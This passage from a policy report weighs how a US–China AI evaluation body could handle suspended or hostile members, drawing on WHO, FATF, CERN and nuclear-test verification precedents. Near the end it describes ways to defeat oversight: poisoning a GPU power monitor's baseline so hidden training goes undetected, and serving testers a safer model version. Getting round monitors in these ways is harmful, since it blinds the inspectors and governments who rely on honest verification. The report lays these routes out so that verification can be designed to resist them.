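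Such misuse would be easier to hide than an antenna in a camera relay, because evaluators have to collect a model's answers to do their job, and someone could make an extra copy without installing anything. UNMOVIC's staffing rules would help if the evaluators were employees of the shared body, but the International Network relies on national institutes, whose staff are supposed to answer to their governments.

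A developer would, however, be freer to leave than Iraq was. Iraq had accepted inspections after losing a war, and it faced sanctions and air strikes when it resisted them. An American or Chinese company that submitted a model voluntarily could withdraw it on the first credible report of spying, and its government would probably encourage this. An accusation might end the tests even if the evaluator had done nothing wrong.

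## What happens when a member is suspended or leaves?

A developer could leave a shared body over a spying scandal, and the other members can sometimes remove a member, but neither step has to end all contact. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in 1949 and 1950, but delegations from several of these countries were back by 1957. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, suspended Russia in 2023 but still holds it to those standards. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its agreements with Russia in 2024 but kept its link with an international institute outside Moscow.

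### Suspension, expulsion, withdrawal and pauses

A suspended member loses some or all of its rights but still belongs to the body. Expulsion ends membership against the member's will, while withdrawal is the member's own decision. In a pause, meetings stop but nobody's membership changes, as when the BIS suspended its board meetings in 1939. The rules differ from body to body, but the usual effects are:

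| | Votes | Data | Money | Staff | Existing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The member loses some or all of them | It may stop receiving new papers | It still owes dues | Its seconded experts may have to leave | Continue |
| Expulsion | End | Access ends, but the member keeps its copies | Old debts remain | Its seconded experts leave | Mostly end |
| Withdrawal | End, often after a notice period | Access ends, but the member keeps its copies | It owes dues until the exit takes effect | It recalls its own people | Mostly end after the notice period |
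| Pause | Nobody votes, but nobody loses the right to | Routine exchanges may continue | Members still owe dues | The secretariat stays | Continue |

Not every body provides for both expulsion and withdrawal. ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor in France, cannot expel a member, and the WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal. A member can also end its participation without formally withdrawing, as the United States did in December 1941, when the FBI stopped sending material to the International Criminal Police Commission (ICPC).

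### How the WHO refused to let the Soviet Union leave

In February 1949, less than a year after the WHO was founded, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus), which had separate seats, announced that they no longer considered themselves members. Bulgaria followed in November, and Albania, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania had also given notice by the end of 1950. The WHO's usual count of seven departures apparently leaves out Ukraine and Byelorussia.

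The Soviet telegrams complained that the WHO was doing too little to control disease and spread medical knowledge, and that its administration cost too much. But the Soviet Union had never paid its dues, according to *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency*, a newspaper report from the time. The three Soviet republics owed £87,500 towards that year's budget of £1 million.

The complaint about medical knowledge was better founded. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes Poland's anger that the WHO could not obtain Podbielniak extractors, machines used to make penicillin, and had not challenged the United States about it. China makes similar complaints about chip controls. History of Medicine in Ireland's *The Establishment of the World Health Organization* (2017) adds that countries such as Hungary had their own grievances, so it would be wrong to assume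 that they left only because Moscow told them to.

Brock Chisholm, the WHO's Canadian director-general, refused to accept the resignations and asked other governments to help reverse them, according to another press report, *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations*. He argued that members could not withdraw because the constitution did not provide for it, and called the absent states "inactive" members. The UN yearbook chapter *The World Health Organization (WHO)* still counted the four states that had given notice by the end of 1949 among the WHO's 68 members.

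In July 1955 a Soviet delegate announced that his country would resume its activity in the WHO, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *World Health Organisation*. Stalin had died two years earlier, and the Soviet Union had since joined other UN agencies, so the WHO's patience was probably not the main reason for the return. But inactive status made returning easier, because the Soviet Union did not have to reapply and the other members did not have to vote on readmitting it.

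Inactive members still owed dues, so a returning state faced a bill for all the years it had been away. In May 1956 the members agreed that a returning state would pay in full for the years in which it had taken part and 5 per cent for the others, as summarised in *World Health Organization* (2009). If its annual dues had stayed the same, six years of absence would have cost it 30 per cent of one year's dues. Delegations from the Soviet Union, Albania, Bulgaria and Poland attended the 1957 assembly, and Romania was also resuming its membership, according to the United Nations yearbook for that year.

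The Soviet bloc gained little from the walkout. The WHO set up an expert committee on antibiotics in 1950, but its members knew that sharing penicillin technology would meet political opposition. They crossed out a sentence in a draft of their first report recalling that the WHO's members had asked for "all possible measures" to encourage production. The WHO lost money and the help of Soviet doctors. The Soviet bloc did not found a rival world health organisation, which made it easier for the bloc to return. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox, which the WHO declared complete in 1980.

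### Argentina and the United States in 2026

The WHO still relies on this precedent. Argentina has announced its withdrawal, citing the Vienna Convention, the main treaty governing treaties. Article 56 allows withdrawal from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised members in January not to accept Argentina's notice as effective, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*.

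Paraguay wanted the members of the WHO to recognise Argentina's withdrawal, and a group led by Norway did not. In a compromise on 22 May, the members took note of Argentina's announcement and resolved that no further action was "desirable" at this stage (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*). The wording came from a 1950 resolution on the Soviet bloc, according to the news agency BSS. Argentina has stayed in the WHO's regional body for the Americas, so it keeps some of the contacts it would otherwise lose.

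The United States is the only WHO member that reserved a right to leave when it joined, provided it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced in January that the exit was complete. The WHO disputes this because about $280 million in US dues for 2024 and 2025 is unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that WHO members agreed in May to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains.

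The United States remains on the list, but it has stopped paying and recalled all its personnel. The WHO has cut its budget by 21 per cent and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Inactive status leaves open a return under a later American government.

### Russia's suspension from the FATF

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and checks whether countries follow them. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF barred Russia from leadership posts and from decisions about standards. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023. It had never suspended a country before, according to *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023) by the American law firm Orrick.

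Russia must still apply the FATF's standards and pay its dues. It also keeps its full rights in the Eurasian Group, a regional body that applies the same standards and includes China and India. This leaves an indirect channel between Russia and the FATF. The Eurasian Group's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023) shows that the group's secretariat attended the meeting at which the FATF suspended Russia. Russia did not need to build an alternative because it already belonged to a body that the FATF recognised.

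The FATF justified the suspension mainly by the war, which it said ran counter to its "core principles". It also mentioned reports of arms trading with countries under UN sanctions, and hostile cyber activity. It did not accuse Russia of failing to supervise its banks, so Russia could not expect to regain its rights by improving its supervision. This limits the suspension's use as pressure, though it was clearer as a statement of principle. Ukraine's finance minister, Serhiy Marchenko, called it a signal to use "extreme caution" in any dealings with Russian finance, according to Law360's *Financial Crime Watchdog Suspends Russian Membership*.

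Russia's financial intelligence agency replied that the suspension placed no obligations or restrictions on financial institutions in Russia or abroad, according to TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists*. That is broadly right, because the FATF applies pressure mainly through its blacklist, which it uses to tell banks to treat a country's transactions as dangerous. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* shows that in October 2026 the blacklist still contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

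The European Union has gone further on its own by putting Russia on a separate list of countries with a high risk of money laundering. The decision took effect in January 2026, according to the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. The EU cited specific weaknesses, including doubts about the independence of Russia's financial intelligence agency and its ability to cooperate with agencies abroad. The agency called the decision political and said the EU had not identified any concrete failings. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, gave that view some support by welcoming the listing as a way to push Russia into real negotiations.

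Suspension may have protected the FATF's internal discussions, but officials in the Eurasian Group still do much of the same work with Russia. The knowledge the FATF lost is hard to measure. Russian experts no longer help review other countries, and the FATF has less direct contact with a government whose financial links to Iran and North Korea worry it.

Russia's suspension from the FATF has become routine. Ministers reaffirmed it in April 2026, according to Minfin's *FATF ухвалила декларацію про посилення боротьби зі схемами рф та Ірану* (2026). In June the FATF mentioned it in a single sentence and issued no separate statement on Russia. The Ukrainian article *Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF*, from OBOZ.UA, presented this as a sign of fading interest. On 30 October the *FATF* page of Vesti.ru, the Russian state broadcaster's site, reported that the suspension was still in force.

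### CERN and Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member state, and its scientists worked there under a cooperation agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's governing council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless either side gave six months' notice. CERN gave notice, and the agreement expired on 30 November 2024. A similar agreement with Belarus had expired that June. Letting the agreement expire was a gentler legal step than breaking it, and it gave scientists more than two years to finish their work or find another employer.

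Estimates of how many scientists had to stop working with CERN vary with the date and the people counted. About 1,000 scientists based in Russia worked with CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases*. That total included several hundred at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, whom CERN did not cut off. In September 2024 a CERN spokesman said the decision would affect fewer than 500, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. On the final day of cooperation, Glavnoe's *CERN stops co-operation with Russian scientists* (2024), citing Swiss media, put the number at about 350. About 15 Belarusians had already lost their access.

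When CERN ended cooperation with Russia, it excluded Russian institutions rather than Russian nationals. The council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, allowed Russian scientists employed by institutes elsewhere to continue. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could therefore stay, while a physicist of any nationality employed in Moscow had to leave.

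CERN also kept its agreement with JINR, which is based in Russia but is an international organisation with 16 member countries. *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a CERN notice for visiting researchers, confirmed in a version still online in June 2026 that JINR's participation continues under the restrictions of March 2022. Scientists have told The Insider, a Russian news outlet critical of the Kremlin, that CERN plans to stop newcomers from joining through JINR but let people with existing contracts continue. CERN has not publicly confirmed this.

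### Was CERN right to do it?

CERN's researchers disagreed about the decision. Some wanted to condemn Russia's actions, while others thought joint science could keep peaceful communication open when little else did. Supporters could point out that Russian state institutes are part of the government that started the war. Opponents could answer that the physicists who lost access had little influence over that government and were among the Russians with the closest ties to the West.

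CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russia is best understood as a statement of principle. Protecting information can't have been the main purpose, because CERN publishes its results, and a rule meant to keep secrets from Moscow would hardly have left in place the link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna. There is also no sign that the decision changed Russian policy. CERN lost money, experienced staff and contacts with Russian institutes. Russia had a smaller alternative in NICA, a particle collider that JINR had been building since long before the war.

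ITER shows how much the choice depends on what a project needs. Russia remains a full member and contributes 9.1 per cent of the project, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026), which mitk.am republished in Armenian. Russia supplies the gyrotrons that heat the plasma and one of the large magnet coils that shape it. Even if ITER's rules allowed the other members to expel Russia, they would then have to find new suppliers for parts that few companies can make.

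Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, argues that ITER gives Russia access to advanced technology, some of it with possible military uses. She thinks CERN's example shows that European institutions have the legal means to exclude Russia but lack the political will. CERN did act when it wanted to, but it only had to let an agreement expire. ITER would have to change or break its founding treaty, and it depends on parts that Russia has not yet delivered.

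### If an AI testing body excluded a member

An AI testing body would have more secrets to protect than CERN or the FATF. A suspended Chinese or American institute would stop receiving new test questions and warnings, but would keep everything it had already copied. The remaining members would have to replace the copied questions before they could trust any score from that country's developers. They would also lose access to the institute's findings about its country's unreleased models, and perhaps their emergency contact for when an AI agent escapes.

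Members would also have to decide whom an exclusion covered. CERN's rule goes by employer, so it would let a Chinese engineer employed by a laboratory in Singapore keep working with the body. The American directive on Anthropic's models in June went by nationality, so it would have excluded the same engineer. Going by employer keeps more expertise in the body but gives little protection against someone secretly helping a former employer. An excluded Chinese institute could still work with other governments through WAICO, which would give China partners but not access to closed American models.

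## Which rules limit the harm a hostile member can do?

Removing a member does not recover what it has copied or undo the delays it has caused, so a shared body also needs rules that limit a hostile member while it still belongs. These rules often conflict, because a rule that prevents capture can make obstruction easier.

### Counting the votes

Suppose four members of a 15-member council form a bloc that is hostile to the rest. The United States and China would each see the other's friends as this bloc, so each should check how a voting rule would work if its own friends were the bloc.

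| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Can the four block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | 1 | Yes |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | No |
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | No |

Nobody can capture a consensus-based council by vote, but one member can stop it from publishing a report. Under a two-thirds rule, the bloc would need two more votes to block a decision and six more to pass one of its own. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) points out that the US Senate's two-thirds rule for approving treaties gives one-third plus one of the senators a "minority veto".

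Members that lose a majority vote may ignore the result. OPCW members outvoted Russia in 2018, but Syria still refused to admit the investigators. A council could therefore require a member's consent before asking it to hand over a model, since no vote could force it to. It could use two-thirds votes for things the other members can do themselves, such as publishing a report or approving a budget. The council's mandate should continue until two-thirds vote to end it, so that a single veto could not close it, as vetoes closed the UN inquiries on Syria and North Korea.

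Settling in advance what happens when members can't agree also helps. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in a 1990 protocol to their *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). The protocol let each country measure the other's larger explosions. If the country preparing a test added another explosive canister and the two sides could not agree on a new timetable within 15 days, it had to delay the test until at least 180 days after it announced the change. The country that had changed its plans gained nothing by stalling, because its own test was delayed. An AI body could similarly require its staff to publish a report's findings, with the objections attached, if members still disagreed after a month.

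### Quorum, officers, headquarters and staff

A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a decision to count. Suppose the quorum is eight and the council counts only the votes cast. If only eight members attend, six votes are enough for a two-thirds majority, so the hostile bloc of four needs just two allies to pass any proposal. Heydrich became president of the ICPC in a similar way, because the organisers left out members they could not reach.

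The council can prevent this by requiring ten votes however many members attend. An absence then has the same effect as a vote against, which may slow decisions. The quorum should also be no higher than 11, because with a quorum of 12 the bloc of four could stop every meeting by staying away.

Rotating the presidency limits how long one country can control the agenda. However, the body loses experience when the president changes, and each rival has to accept that the other will sometimes hold the office. The council should elect a named person for a fixed term, unlike the ICPC, which tied its presidency to a police post that Germany could fill. A small group of members should also be able to add items to the agenda without the president's permission.

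In 2024, IAPS proposed a compromise for the International Network's secretariat. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places, and one to three other members would hold rotating places. This would preserve experience, but if China joined, it could reasonably see the secretariat as controlled by its rivals.

A movable headquarters protects members if the host turns hostile or loses its territory. The founding agreement could name a second site, keep copies of the files there, and let the other members order a move without the host's consent. A second site costs money and gives spies another target. The host could also seize whatever was left in the old building, so the best protection is to keep little of value in it.

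Staff employed and paid by the body are less exposed to pressure from a national government, which is why UNMOVIC stopped relying on borrowed inspectors. But a body that hires its own staff would have to compete with AI companies for people, and it would lose some of the inside knowledge that staff on loan bring. A member that pays much of the budget can also cripple the body by stopping payment. IAPS mentions contributions based on factors such as national income, but these would make a US–China body depend most on the two members most likely to quarrel, so a cap on each member's share would be safer.

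### Suspension rules

Members should agree on the grounds for suspension before anyone has a particular country in mind. Suitable grounds would include falsifying results, using shared material against another member and refusing an agreed recheck. These all concern the body's own work, unlike the war that led the FATF to suspend Russia. A suspended member could therefore regain its rights by correcting its conduct in the body, and the rules should include the steps for doing so.

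The accused member would not vote, and suspending it would take ten of the other 14 votes. It could lose access to new test questions as soon as several members formally accused it, because otherwise it could copy material while the council debated. This restriction should expire after perhaps 60 days, so that a few members could not use accusations to shut out a rival indefinitely. The accused should keep its emergency contact throughout, since an escaped AI agent would be just as dangerous during a dispute.

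Written grounds for suspension make it easier for outsiders to see when the majority has broken its own rules, but ten hostile votes could still suspend an innocent member.

### Core, associate and observer members

Tiered membership limits what a hostile member can access. In the IAPS proposal, core members are countries with established safety institutes or an equivalent. They vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they need strong cybersecurity. Associate members join working groups and see selected material but cannot vote. Observers, who may be companies, universities, international organisations or individuals, take part in particular projects.

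IAPS suggested that China could be an associate, or that Chinese institutions and experts could be observers. The possible observers it named included Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It also proposed temporary working groups to try out new partners, because if cooperation failed, any problems would end with the project.

The proposal keeps companies at observer level and advises them not to give the whole Network access to unreleased models. One reason is that the Network has no power over a company that stops cooperating. Companies may also want to choose which governments see their secrets, particularly because the EU's AI Office can regulate them.

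Associate or observer status would reduce the risks of capture and spying, but China might refuse it. IAPS made its proposal before CnAISDA existed, and China now has a better claim to having an equivalent national body. Giving China a lower status because of geopolitics would confirm Beijing's suspicion that the rules exist to contain it. A member also has less reason to stay if it has no vote and sees little of the body's work.

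Access could depend on the subject instead of the country. China and the United States might both be full members for work on common definitions, but neither would see the other's tests of hacking ability. IAPS makes a related suggestion that institutes share methods for evaluations that touch on national security only if their countries already exchange intelligence. Access by subject would require more administration, and members would have to agree on which subjects are sensitive.

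### Running the same test at home

Rivals can also test separately. Each institute runs an agreed test on its own country's models in its own building, and the two then exchange results. Bucknall and colleagues call work that parties do independently towards a common goal "coordination", and work they do jointly "collaboration". Separate testing is mostly coordination, and neither institute hosts visitors who could spy.

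The two institutes would first agree on the tasks, the settings, the number of attempts and how to mark the answers. Both would then test the same open-weight model. If one institute found that the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks and the other found 40 per cent, their methods would differ in practice, and they would need to find out why before comparing their own countries' models.

The institutes would also need to stop developers from training on the test questions. Each institute could write half of the questions and reveal its half on the day of the test. By then, each developer should have given its institute a fixed copy of the model.

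With separate testing, each institute would still report on its own country, as Russia's anti-doping laboratory did, so each would need to provide evidence that the other side can check.

### Duplicate records and signed data

The 1990 protocol required the visiting scientists to make two identical copies of their readings after an explosion, while the hosts watched. The hosts chose one copy, and the visitors took the other home and kept no other data. Both governments then knew exactly what the visitors had learned, and neither could change its copy without contradicting the other's.

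AI evaluators could do this with digital signatures. An institute would use a secret key to compute a code from its results file, and anyone with the matching public key could check who signed the file and whether it had changed since. The institute could also give its partner a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, but the hash does not reveal the contents. The partner could then hold proof of what the file contained on the day of the test without reading the dangerous answers in it.

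This takes little effort, and it exposes later tampering. If the Moscow laboratory had deposited hashes of its data in 2015, its changes in 2018 and 2019 would have been obvious. But the laboratory had also reported false results from the start, and a signature on those results would have proved only who sent them.

### Rechecking results at random

Rechecking can catch results that were false from the start. If a share *f* of an institute's results is false and its partner rechecks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is about:

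*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of the results are false, each recheck has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on an honest one, and the chance that all *n* rechecks do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 5 per cent of the results are false and the partner rechecks 60, it has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false result. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes 3/*f* rechecks.

The total number of results hardly matters if it is much larger than *n*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for records from a data centre. In its example, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

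Random rechecks are much more likely to expose a false score than one false answer. Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 safety tasks and its government wants to report only 100 failures. The institute would have to falsify 100 results, and 60 random rechecks would almost certainly find at least one of them. But if it hid only the model's most dangerous answer, 60 rechecks would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. The partner should therefore recheck all of the most serious tasks and a random sample of the rest.

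The formula also assumes that the institute can't predict which results its partner will choose, so the partner should draw them only after the institute has deposited its hashes. If neither trusts the other to make the draw, each can submit a sealed number. They then open both and use the sum to select the results, so neither can control the choice alone.

The original model and records must also still exist, and the recheck must be able to detect false results. If it detects only half of them, the chance of success in the first example falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. Honest results can also look false, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If this happens in one out of a hundred rechecks of honest results, 60 such rechecks have a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The partner should therefore rerun a suspicious task several times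 before accusing anyone.

### How rivals measured each other's bombs

A recheck can reveal a developer's secrets unless the two sides limit what the checker sees. An information barrier lets an inspector confirm an agreed fact without seeing the secret data behind it. The United States and the Soviet Union tested the procedures for this kind of inspection in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

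The 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it. From 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on estimates from seismic waves. Rock under the Nevada test site weakens these waves more than rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal American one. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the American estimates corrected for only about half of this difference. Two AI institutes could make a similar mistake if they compared scores without first testing a common model.

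President Reagan preferred to measure the power of test explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Scientists buried a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed and shortened it. From how quickly the cable shortened, they could work out the speed of the shock wave and therefore the power of the explosion. The method required scientists to work at the other country's test site.

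American and Soviet nuclear weapons specialists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an archived history of cooperation between the two countries' laboratories. They agreed on one explosion at each country's site, which both sides would measure. The American explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective without being intrusive.

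The first CORRTEX measurement embarrassed the White House because it put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, although the State Department insisted that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The error is not surprising, because misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The experiment was useful partly because it tested the instruments before either country depended on them to prove cheating.

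Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol for weapons tests protected both sides' secrets in several ways:

- A cable so close to a bomb could pick up signals unrelated to the size of the explosion, so the visitors had to fit an "anti-intrusiveness device" that cut them off. The host supplied it from models both sides had approved, and neither side could touch it unless the other was watching.
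- Visitors who brought two identical sets of measuring equipment let the host choose which set they would use. The host could inspect the other for up to 30 days without them. A visitor who hid a listening device in one set would have had an even chance of handing it over.
- Both sides sealed the visitors' recording rooms whenever the visitors were away, and they could remove the seals only in each other's presence.

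These precautions were slow and expensive and required months of notice. They also could not detect a secret explosion, because CORRTEX works only if someone buries the cable beforehand. Van der Vink, who worked for a seismology consortium, and Paine, who worked for an environmental group, argue that some American officials liked this limitation because they wanted to delay a complete test ban. Both wrote as critics of that policy, but they quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy.

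The experiment also introduced weapons scientists from the two countries to each other. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered this more important than the measurements. It helped that relations were already improving under Gorbachev. A similar experiment on AI would be harder to arrange during a dispute over chips, but it could be just as limited. Each country could choose one model and let the other try its methods on that model.

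### Checking claims about AI models and computing

Computing is harder to check than a nuclear explosion because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm both that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that it isn't doing other work in secret, in known or hidden data centres. The study covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and proposes six sources of evidence.

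| Source of evidence | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some related security features are common, but a state might defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Physical sensors | Instruments measure signals such as power use and compare them with the declared work | Needs sensors, secure enclosures and better models of normal use |
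| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but people may lie |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | In use, but other states may not believe the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each source could eventually provide useful evidence alone, and that together they would make cheating much harder. They base this on existing research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, and have not demonstrated that the plan works. They expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers have built and tried to defeat them.

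In a 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for all the data entering and leaving a data centre. It would record hashes of the data, and an inspector could later demand the data behind any hash for checking in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the gateway sent to the inspector, so neither side would have to trust a chip that the other had made. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but the designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The gateway would not stop secret work inside the data centre, but it would make the results harder to get out, provided inspectors could rule out hidden connections.

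The physical sensors have been tested on a small scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the current pattern of the declared work, which in this test was answering questions or sitting idle, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which someone hid training among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

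Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the monitor by slipping some training into the inspectors' recording of permitted work. The inspectors set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples. Adding 18 samples of training, or a minute and a half, raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong, and it still passed a check in which the inspectors ran ordinary training. The test used one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt its methods to the monitor. A data centre with thousands of chips would be much harder to monitor.

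Checks on where chips are and who uses them may be available sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that could be ready in about a year and might also support an international agreement. But these methods are mainly meant to enforce American export controls, so China would probably distrust them even if they worked.

Counting computing power does not show whether a model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing power used for training as a substitute for a safety standard, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write one. A joint evaluation body would get more immediate value from a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer is running.

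### A small joint evaluation body

A first US–China body could work without most of this technology if it tested only released models and avoided the most dangerous subjects. Suppose China and its partners have four of the 15 seats, the United States and its allies have four, and countries outside both groups have seven, and a decision needs ten votes. Developers are non-voting observers who join projects where the staff need their help.

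The body has its headquarters in one of the seven other countries and a second site in another. It employs about 20 people and elects its director for a single three-year term. No member pays more than a tenth of the budget. The body stores reports, hashes and test questions, but no unpublished model weights or undisclosed software flaws.

Its main project compares how well models refuse harmful requests in different languages. Each round has five steps:

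1. The American and Chinese institutes agree on a method and try it on the same open-weight model.
2. Each tests released models from its own country on 1,000 requests and deposits a hash of the full record.
3. A joint draw selects 60 results from each side, and the staff add the most serious ones.
4. The other side's institute repeats those tasks on the public version of the model, several times each.
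5. The staff tell the developers about any serious failures, wait an agreed time for repairs, and then publish the scores with any objections.

The method would be public, so much of the discussion would probably qualify for the American export exemption for standards work. Lawyers would still need to check each exchange with a listed organisation.

### Could a hostile member defeat it?

One rival's bloc would need the votes of six of the seven unaligned members to capture the council. It might win them with loans or threats, and no voting rule prevents that. A hostile host could seize the offices, but it would gain little that the members did not already have, and the staff could continue working at the second site. The most likely form of capture is a director who quietly favours one side when deciding which failures count as serious. Publishing methods and objections would make this bias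 easier to notice, and a single term would limit how long it lasted.

Each rival would have four votes and would need two other members to join it to block a report. Together the two rivals would have eight votes, enough to block anything, which is hard to avoid in a body that depends on both. Either rival could also withdraw its own models from testing. The other members could still test the public versions and publish the results, as long as the developer sold access abroad or released the weights. If the developer did neither, they could only report the refusal. A rival that stopped paying would reduce the budget by at most a tenth.

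The rechecks would probably expose an institute that falsified enough results to raise its country's score substantially. A developer could still evade them by recognising the testers' accounts and giving those accounts a safer version of the model. Testers could make this harder by buying access through ordinary accounts, but they couldn't rule out the deception for a closed model.

Spies would find little to steal except the details of unrepaired failures. The staff could reduce the risk of theft by giving those details only to the developer and the institute that did the recheck.

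This body would miss a more urgent danger, the hacking abilities of unreleased models. To test those abilities, a developer would have to let a rival check results on a model with its safeguards removed, and would again face Coe and Vaynman's full trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The two institutes could start by testing open-weight models on programs with planted flaws. Neither country would have reason to risk a closed model until the institutes had shown that an information barrier worked on the open-weight ones.
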